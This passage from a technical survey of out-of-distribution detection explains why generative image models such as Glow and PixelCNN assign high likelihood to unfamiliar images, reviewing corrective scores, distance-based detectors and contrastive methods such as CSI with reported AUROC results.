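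Just and Ghosal (2019) raised and tested this objection in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*. They fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 on SVHN, with an AUROC of 100%. Masked autoregressive flows, which do not use convolutions, also reached 100%. Detecting MNIST digits after training on FashionMNIST was harder. The Gaussian scored 87%, and masked autoregressive flows scored 92% with a small network but 74% with a much larger one. SVHN's smaller variance therefore does not make every density model assign it higher likelihood, and a full explanation must also cover what Glow, PixelCNN and VAEs learn about the relations between pixels.

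### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and Jang discovered the CIFAR-10 and SVHN failure independently in 2018, and proposed a remedy, which they developed further with Alemi. Like Nalisnick and colleagues, they trained five models from different starting weights. But instead of only averaging, they subtracted the variance of the five log-likelihoods:

s(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

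where θ stands for the parameters of one model. They called the score WAIC, after the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion from which they adapted it. The reasoning is the same as for deep ensembles of classifiers, but here the models must disagree strongly about an unfamiliar image. The 3,300-bit gap is about 2,290 in natural logarithms, so the five values for a house number would need a standard deviation of at least 48 to close it.

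In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, the disagreement was large enough. They used Glow for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for FashionMNIST.

| Training data | OOD images | AUROC, one model | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images upside down | 50.6% | 50.4% |
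| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 42.3% | 76.6% |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 92.0% | 98.7% |

Choi and colleagues were puzzled by WAIC's success and wrote that it should not work. In a simulation with ensembles of Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre of the distribution, just like the likelihood, even though high-dimensional Gaussians almost never produce points there. They suggested that the likelihood a model assigns to an image of a house number depends heavily on the model's starting weights and design, which would make the variance across models large.

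Other researchers could not reproduce the result. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues computed WAIC with five of their own Glows, and the scores for SVHN overlapped with those for CIFAR-10 or exceeded them. Neither the optimiser nor the early stopping that Choi and colleagues had used made a difference. Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five continuous flows. WAIC raised the AUROC for SVHN from 10.5% to 33.2%, which was still worse than guessing because the five models disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 images as on SVHN images. When they trained the models on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood had worked, WAIC lowered the AUROC from 98.0% to 74.5%.

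## Explanations and repairs for generative detectors, from 2019

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generates a house number. From 2019 on, researchers offered several explanations for this, most with a new detection score. The explanations partly overlap, and some of the scores are more successful than the explanations behind them.

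### Typical sets

One explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely fall where its density is highest. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin, so its density peaks at the origin. But the squared distance of a sample is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so nearly all samples lie close to a radius of √3072, or about 55. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at that radius, but samples practically never fall near the origin because the volume there is so small.

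The typical set contains the points whose value of −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 to flag inputs outside the model's typical set, including those with suspiciously high likelihood. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

ε̂ = |−(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − H|

They estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. To set a threshold, they draw 50 random batches of size M from held-out ID images, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

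| Glow trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because the average likelihood of a batch varies much less than the likelihoods of single images. But unfamiliar inputs seldom arrive in separate batches. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, applied the same idea to single images, scoring each by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 8% with plain likelihood to 85%. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 58%, and for CelebA faces it fell from 62% to 46%.

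The test fails whenever OOD images have ordinary likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR images nearly the same likelihoods, so even large batches did not help. Results also depend on the model. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test missed nearly all batches of 25 notMNIST letters, whereas with a VAE it flagged 99% of batches of two.

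A flow maps images to a space where the training data should follow a standard Gaussian, so another check is whether an image lands near the expected radius, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with the CIFAR-10 model, and it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers. With the FashionMNIST model, where the expected radius is 28, it flagged no batches of digits. This check ignores the volume term of the likelihood, and a trained flow's latent vectors may not be exactly Gaussian.

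Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also started from typical sets but used a different test. They transformed images so that the training data became white noise, and flagged an input if its transformed version still had any pattern. They took the test's success as evidence that plain likelihood can fail without the model being wrong.

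### Image complexity and entropy

Serrà and colleagues noticed that simpler images get higher likelihoods. They took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the images became simpler. They also measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

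Their remedy is to compare the model with the compressor. Let L(x) be the compressed size in bits per dimension, and let b(x) be the model's bits per dimension. With higher scores for ID inputs, the complexity-corrected score is

s(x) = L(x) − b(x)

Suppose an image of a frog takes 5.0 bits per dimension with the compressor and 3.5 with the model, while an image of a house number takes 2.7 and 2.4. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the frog has the higher score, 1.5 compared with 0.3. Training on CIFAR-10 has made the model much better than a general-purpose compressor at encoding frogs, but only slightly better at encoding house numbers.

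The table gives the AUROC of models trained on CIFAR-10. The "compressed size" column uses no generative model and treats small files as ID.

| OOD images | Glow likelihood | Compressed size | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8% | 8% | 95% | 93% |
| Traffic signs | 61% | 36% | 93% | 87% |
| CelebA | 62% | 41% | 86% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
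| Tiny ImageNet | 66% | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56% | – | 62% | 51% |

Glow's likelihood detected house numbers no better than the size of a compressed file did. The correction helped greatly on far-OOD images and much less on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Even the 74% for CIFAR-100 overstates how well the corrected score detects OOD images, because Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ID examples. The last row shows that this score partly separates those images from CIFAR-10's own test images, so some of the apparent success comes from Glow's closer fit to images it trained on.

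The choice of compressor also matters. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84% with PNG and 49% with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues suggest using better compressors, but JPEG2000 did slightly better than FLIF on house numbers (97% against 95%).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave this pattern a theoretical basis. If q is the OOD distribution and p_θ is the model, the average log-likelihood of OOD images is

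E_q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p_θ) − H(q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits q. The entropy H(q) measures how varied the OOD images are and doesn't depend on the model. Suppose CIFAR-10 has an entropy of 10,000 bits and SVHN has 6,000. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 gives CIFAR-10 images an average log-likelihood of −10,000 bits. SVHN images then score higher on average unless the KL divergence exceeds 4,000 bits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also prove that if the gap between the average scores is large compared with the variation in scores within each dataset, almost every OOD image will score higher than almost every ID image.

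Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out a difficulty with their own explanation. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model gives them zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. Real models give them high likelihood, so poor fit must be part of the problem. The two researchers did not measure how much each term contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

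### What flows learn from pixels

Low entropy leaves open why a model trained on animals and vehicles fits house numbers so well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the answer in the coupling layers. They write a coupling layer's change to one part of the image, a, as

a → (a + t(b)) × exp(s(b))

where the networks s and t depend only on the other part, b. The volume term of the likelihood rewards large values of s. But a large s also magnifies the output, which pushes the latent vector into regions of low density, unless a + t(b) is close to zero. To keep it close to zero, −t(b) must predict a. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the layers can predict some pixels from the others.

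In a common design, a and b alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every pixel in a has neighbours in b. In any smooth image, the colours of those neighbours predict the pixel well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothing and found that its layers also predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well.

They next split images into top and bottom halves, so that neighbouring pixels could no longer help with the prediction. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it.

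If these shortcuts cause the problem, blocking them should help. One way to block them was a mask that sends information through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. Another was a narrow bottleneck in the networks s and t. With either change, clothing had a higher average likelihood than digits. In flows trained on CelebA, however, house numbers were still slightly more likely than faces with the bottleneck, and about as likely with the new mask.

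The flows were flexible enough to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, the flows separated the two. Ordinary training does not require this separation, because its objective depends only on the density at the training images. A flow could assign more probability to any set of house-number images, taking it from other images outside the training set, without changing the training likelihood. The architecture and the training procedure determine where the remaining probability goes.

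Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of pixels. The AUROC was close to 100% for flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, it was 73%, far better than with pixels but still low for such different images.

Their account fits coupling flows best, but PixelCNN and VAEs also fail, and they have no coupling layers. The account may still partly apply to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, many of them neighbours. It is harder to apply to the block neural autoregressive flow that Just and Ghosal tested, which has neither coupling layers nor convolutions. After training on clothing, that flow detected digits with an AUROC of only 50%.

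The choice of latent distribution also affects likelihood. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a single Gaussian suits clustered data poorly. A flow that stretches one cluster to cover both trousers and trainers must leave some density in the gap between them. They gave each class its own peak in the latent space. For a Glow trained on trousers and trainers, this raised the average negative log-likelihood of digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But the problem persisted when they trained a model with a single Gaussian on one class alone, so gaps between clusters cannot be the whole explanation. They also had to use small subsets of the data, because complete datasets would have required many clusters.

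### Error in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. If so, house numbers have zero density under that distribution, and a perfect model would detect every one by likelihood alone. The typical-set explanation requires house numbers to be possible CIFAR-10 images, in which case no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly.

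Just and Ghosal's results suggest little overlap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. They reduced each image to 30 numbers and trained a tiny network with three hidden units to tell the datasets apart. It classified 99% of SVHN images and 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The error in the density can be too small to notice in any other way. Suppose there are a million possible ID images, all equally likely, and 100 possible OOD images with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly assigns slightly more than a ten-thousandth of the total probability to the OOD images makes each of them more likely than any ID image. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of ID images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and the model would generate an OOD image only about once in 10,000 samples. If the OOD images were a still smaller fraction of all possible images, an even smaller error would have the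 same effect.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a biased coin comes up heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but it is not in the typical set, whose members have about 75% heads. Replacing one of these members with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, yet the new set excludes an ordinary sequence. A small set with nearly all the probability therefore need not be the right boundary for ID inputs. They think typicality scores often work because they happen to correct a known error of the models, which assign too much density to some OOD images.

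The claim that the two distributions do not overlap cannot be tested, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also give evidence that estimation error is not the only cause of failure. They compared OOD images with images generated by the model itself, and found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave digits higher likelihood than its own samples. The model's density is correct by definition for those samples, so a likelihood detector can fail even with the right density. Estimation error may still explain why the model gives digits so much density.

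### Thin regions of high density

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a region can have very high density but almost no probability. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along that surface. It is two for the surface of a sphere and one for a curve.

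Imagine a model with two clusters. Each has width σ along its surface and a much smaller width ε in every other direction. The ID cluster contains nearly all the probability, while the OOD cluster has a tiny share δ and extends in k fewer directions. The ratio of their peak densities is then roughly

p(OOD) / p(ID) ≈ δ (σ/ε)^k

Each missing direction multiplies the density by σ/ε. If σ is ten times ε and the OOD cluster has 1,000 fewer dimensions than the ID cluster, the OOD cluster can hold only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability and still have a density 10⁹⁰⁰ times as high. The model will never generate such an image in practice. Swapping the datasets removes the problem because an OOD cluster with more dimensions than the ID cluster cannot have a high density without a large share of the probability.

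The resulting detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are above a threshold. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by counting the directions in latent space in which a small step noticeably changes the image. No single cutoff for this change worked on every dataset, so they set the cutoff to make the count match another estimate of dimension on the training images. With flows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 6% to 94%.

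That figure somewhat overstates the method's performance. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false positive rate in many ways, and the AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each rate. An engineer without OOD examples would not know which pair to choose. The best pair can also never do worse than likelihood alone, since one can set the threshold on dimension low enough to accept every input.

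### Density depends on coordinates

Even a perfect density is a questionable score because it depends on how the input is represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If an invertible function f maps x to a new representation z = f(x), then by the change-of-variables formula that flows use, the density at z is the density at x divided by |det(∂f/∂x)|.

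Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more unusual. Recording x² or x⁴ instead of x keeps the same information but changes the densities. The density of x² is 1 everywhere, so no value looks unusual. The density of x⁴ is 0.62 when x = 0.9 and 50 when x = 0.1, so 0.9 now looks more unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh show that changing the coordinates of a continuous distribution can put its points in any order of density. Typicality scores have the same defect, since a change of coordinates can also make the density uniform, and every point is then perfectly typical. They conclude that one can detect anomalies from density only under assumptions about the coordinates, which researchers rarely state.

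Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density has zero density in every coordinate system, so the argument does not affect OOD inputs that are impossible under the ID distribution. The argument does affect flows, which give every image some density. But it cannot explain PixelCNN's failure, because PixelCNN assigns probabilities to a finite set of images, and renaming those images does not change their probabilities.

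If one knows the OOD distribution q, a better score is available:

s(x) = p(x) / q(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more OOD inputs than the likelihood ratio of p and q for the same share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same determinant, so their ratio stays the same.

Plain likelihood is the special case in which q is constant, so it is the best score if OOD inputs are uniform random noise. Serrà and colleagues found that Glow detected such noise with an AUROC of 100%. Their corrected score is also a log-ratio, divided by the number of dimensions. The compressor corresponds to a distribution in which an image that compresses to n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and this distribution takes the place of q. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that ratios remove the entropy problem. For any reference model r,

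E_q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

The entropy H(q) has cancelled, and what remains is how much better the model fits the OOD images than the reference does.

A detector designed without information about q cannot have such a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every score based on the ID density does no better than guessing on some OOD distributions. For instance, moving each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto the diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the origin, produces a very different distribution. But each sample still has the same density under the Gaussian, so a density threshold has an AUROC of 50%.

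### Ratios to a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed a practical substitute for q in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They argued that an image's background dominates its likelihood, as with the black pixels that surround a digit. They trained one model on the ordinary training images and a second on copies with randomly altered pixels. The alterations destroy much of the object but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is the difference

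s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If the background and the object contribute separate factors to the likelihood, and both models fit the background equally well, the background factor cancels. The score then measures how much better one model fits the object than the other does. The more closely real OOD images resemble samples from the background model, the better the score approximates the optimal ratio.

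Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.7% for detecting digits after training on clothing, and 91% for detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. These results are listed by Serrà and colleagues, who also note that the method has two settings to tune, the amount of alteration and a penalty on large weights.

Later tests were less favourable. Kamkari and colleagues applied the method to their own flows and obtained 67% for digits and 30% for house numbers. The original work used PixelCNN models, so the method may depend on the type of model or on careful tuning. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that detectors which train an additional network on altered images fail for certain OOD datasets. One would expect this from a ratio whose denominator describes only one kind of OOD image.

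### Detection with diffusion models

The likelihood of a diffusion model has the same fault as the likelihood of a flow, but the many small steps in which the model removes noise offer other signals. The simplest is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Since the model has learned to restore only training images, it should restore unfamiliar ones less accurately. The amount of noise matters because too little leaves most of any image intact and too much destroys even a familiar one.

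Graham and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They compared images using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that relies on a separate pretrained network, so their detector depends on more than the diffusion model and its training data.

Goodier and Campbell returned to likelihood in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023). A diffusion model's training objective is a bound on the log-likelihood, with one term for each noise level. They found that the terms for low noise levels depend heavily on how complex the image is, and built a likelihood ratio that corrects for this.

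Kamkari and colleagues instead use the denoising steps to estimate intrinsic dimension. They make many copies of the image, add a very small amount of noise to each, and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the surface on which the model's images lie, so the number of independent directions is the number of dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives the local intrinsic dimension.

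The comparison used shared models, with one flow and one diffusion model for each training set. The table gives AUROC. The last row shows a normalised autoencoder, a model designed for OOD detection, with somewhat lower sample quality as a result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 6% | 39% | 99% | 7% |
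| Flow, complexity correction | 84% | 48% | 77% | 94% |
| Flow, background ratio | 30% | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 94% | 66% | 99% | 95% |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 6% | 36% | 100% | 24% |
| Diffusion, reconstruction | 88% | 63% | 98% | 97% |
| Diffusion, likelihood ratio | 83% | 55% | 33% | 78% |
| Diffusion, likelihood and dimension | 94% | 65% | 100% | 91% |
| Normalised autoencoder | 92% | 89% | 95% | 100% |

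In the third column of results, the corrections make detection worse. Earlier comparisons had mostly left this case out because plain likelihood already does well on it. With SVHN as the ID data, complexity correction lowered the AUROC from 99% to 77%, and both likelihood ratios did worse than guessing. These methods correct for a bias towards simple images, and here the OOD images are the more complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues had to adapt Goodier and Campbell's ratio to a different type of diffusion model, which may explain part of its poor result.

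Reconstruction error and the combination of likelihood and dimension avoided this problem, but both were poor at telling CelebA faces from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Their AUROCs were 63% to 66%, compared with 89% for the normalised autoencoder.

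## Contrastive training and distances between features, from 2020

Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows detect unfamiliar images much better from a classifier's features than from pixels. Other detectors use features without a deep generative model, flagging an input if its features lie too far from those of the training images. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have features unlike those of familiar ones, which ordinary training does not ensure. From 2020, researchers tried to obtain more suitable features through contrastive learning, which trains a network to pull the features of related inputs together and push those of other inputs apart.

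### Distance to the nearest class

The best-known distance score is older. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took an ordinary trained classifier and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features f(x) of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

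s(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the features of a class vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the class means are (0, 0) for cats and (8, 0) for dogs.

| Features of the input | Ordinary distance to cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dog mean | Probability of cat |
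|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 88% |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 99.97% |

The second input is closer to the cat mean in ordinary distance, but it is three standard deviations away and the first is only one and a half, so the second is less familiar by the Mahalanobis score. The last column gives the probability of "cat" under the two Gaussians if both classes are equally common. A detector based on this probability would rank the first input as less familiar.

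Expanding the squared distance shows why. It contains the term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x), which is the same for every class and cancels when the softmax compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in the features, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. But the cancelled term is the one that grows as an input moves away from all the classes, so without it the softmax would still give an input at (0, 100) a 99.97% probability of being a cat.

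Lee and colleagues reasoned from this equivalence in the other direction, suggesting that the features of a softmax classifier might follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. The equivalence does not imply this, because a softmax can also suit features with other distributions. They supported the suggestion by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

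They also made a small change to the input that raises the score, as in ODIN, and added up scores from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation examples. The table shows how well a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.5% | 93.9% |
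| Mahalanobis, with input change | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Without the refinements, the distance beat MSP but not ODIN. Fitting the layer weights normally requires OOD examples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits this step because it biases a detector towards the OOD images used for tuning. Lee and colleagues reported that their method performed just as well when they tuned it on training data alone. Most later researchers have used only the features just before the logits.

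### Two corrections to the Mahalanobis distance

The distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtracted the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class:

relative distance to class c = (distance to class c) − (distance to the single Gaussian)

The relative distance adapts the likelihood ratios used for generative models, with the single Gaussian as the background model. Subtracting the distance to that Gaussian cancels the contribution of directions in which the classes do not differ. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 74.9% with the plain distance to 81.0% with the relative distance, compared with 80.1% for MSP. On a test with bacterial DNA, it rose from 53% to 69%. The plain distance had reached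 66% on new bacteria earlier in training but got worse as the classifier's accuracy improved, while the relative distance stayed stable.

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the relative distance still relies on statistical assumptions that often fail, and that correlations are hard to estimate when there are many features. For example, a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

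Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many failures of the Mahalanobis distance to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, their norms would be nearly equal, but in a SwinV2 transformer trained on ImageNet they varied widely within and between classes. Images with small norms got high scores whether they were familiar or not. This explains why the distance can miss easy cases such as an image of one colour, which produces little activity in the network and hence a small norm.

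Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same for each test input. Across 44 ImageNet networks, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative distance. The SwinV2 detector had failed on ten of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, but failed on none after normalising. Normalising did not help three of the networks, but the norms in two of those were already well behaved.

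### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussians altogether, after a statistical test had shown that the features of each class were not normally distributed. They store the normalised features of the training images, find the k-th closest to the test input, and use minus its distance as the score:

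s(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The search can be made faster by keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet features and reducing k to 10, which worked nearly as well as keeping them all.

Normalisation matters even more here. Suppose a training image has features (10, 0). A familiar image with features (20, 0) points in the same direction but is 10 units away, while an unfamiliar one with features (3, 4) is only 8.1 units away. After normalisation, the distances are 0 and 0.89. On ImageNet, skipping normalisation worsened FPR95 by 61 points. For normalised vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the detector in effect compares directions.

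Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding this distance matches the best possible decision under an estimated density, if OOD features are spread evenly outside the region where ID features are dense. Real OOD features may not be spread this way. As with likelihood, the result depends on the space in which one measures density, which here is determined by training.

With an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for the energy score. This advantage came entirely from images of textures, where its FPR95 was 11%, compared with 54% for the energy score. The energy score was better on images of plants and animals and on two collections of scenes. The nearest-neighbour detector needed features from a different model to do well more generally.

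### The SimCLR loss

Contrastive learning sets a harder task than classification, to tell every training image from every other, and it needs no labels. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It processes a batch of B images as follows:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping and changing the colours, which gives 2B copies.
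2. Compute features for each copy, and pass them through a small additional network, called a projection head, to get a vector z.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every two vectors, sim(z_i, z_j) = z_i·z_j / (‖z_i‖‖z_j‖), which is the cosine of the angle between them.
4. For each copy i, whose partner j comes from the same image, compute the loss

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

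5. Average the loss over all 2B copies and adjust the network to reduce it.

The fraction is a softmax that gives the probability of picking out the partner among the other 2B − 1 copies. The partner is called a positive and the rest are negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most similar copies count. Suppose there are two images, τ = 0.5, and a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and −0.2 to the two negatives. The probability is 76% and the loss is 0.27. If the similarity to the partner were 0.5, the loss would be 0.53. Training therefore makes the features insensitive to crops and colour changes while preserving whatever distinguishes one image from another.

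The choice of alterations determines which changes to an image have little effect on its features. Chen and colleagues found that some alterations, such as rotation, can make the features worse for classification, so SimCLR normally leaves them out.

### CSI: rotated images as negatives

Tack and colleagues used the rejected alterations in a method called CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances". They rotate each image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treat the four versions as different images. Two crops of an upright horse are positives for each other, but a crop of the same horse on its side is a negative. The rotated images stand in for OOD examples, so the network learns to separate familiar images from slightly unfamiliar ones without training on any real OOD data.

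They also add an auxiliary classifier that predicts how far an image has been rotated. They weight its loss equally with the contrastive loss and add the two.

The basic detection score combines two quantities:

s(x) = max over m of sim(z(x), z(x_m)) × ‖z(x)‖

CSI's score is the input's cosine similarity to the nearest training image, x_m, multiplied by the norm of the input's vector. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 to their nearest training image but norms of 20 and 10, their scores are 18 and 9. CSI computes this score for all four rotations of the input, comparing each with training images turned the same way. It then adds the auxiliary classifier's logits for the correct rotations, after scaling all the terms to a similar size. It averages the result over many random crops and colour changes.

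The norm's usefulness is surprising because the loss depends only on angles. Tack and colleagues suspect that a larger norm is an easy way to make two copies of an image more similar. For example, the vectors (n, 1) and (n, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0 when n = 1, 0.8 when n = 3 and 0.98 when n = 10, although the distance between them stays the same. If so, training would lengthen the vectors of the training images, while unfamiliar images would keep shorter ones. For networks trained on a single class of CIFAR-10, the norm alone reached an average AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1%, and their product 93.3%.

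Sun and colleagues also found larger norms for ID images, but they discarded the norm because it distorts the distances between features. Müller and Hein found that in some networks, OOD images do not have smaller norms. The norm is therefore a useful signal in CSI, but it can't be relied on in every classifier.

### What CSI detects

In the one-class test, the network trains on images of one CIFAR-10 class, and images of the other nine count as OOD. CSI averaged an AUROC of 94.3% over the ten classes, up from 90.1% for the previous best method, which trained a network to recognise rotations and shifts, without contrastive learning. The average rose from 79.8% to 89.6% on 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on 30 ImageNet classes.

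Some cases were weaker than the averages. A network trained on cats detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67%, although one trained on dogs detected cats with 90%. A network trained on deer detected horses with 69%, and the reverse gave 94%.

A second test used all the CIFAR-10 images, without their labels, as the ID data. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the generative detectors and of the network that recognises rotations and shifts.

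| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, complexity-corrected | Rotations and shifts | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| LSUN, correctly resized | – | – | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, correctly resized | – | – | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | – | – | 68.1% | 79.3% |

CSI detected the house numbers almost perfectly, although plain likelihood had failed on them. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is more impressive because those images are near-OOD. Tack and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with the CIFAR-10 labels, and its MSP reached 85.8% on CIFAR-100, which was lower than CSI's score without any labels.

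Most of the improvement depended on how training used rotation. SimCLR alone had an average AUROC of 87.9% in the one-class CIFAR-10 test. The table gives the average when Tack and colleagues added different alterations to it.

| Added alteration | As a positive | As a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
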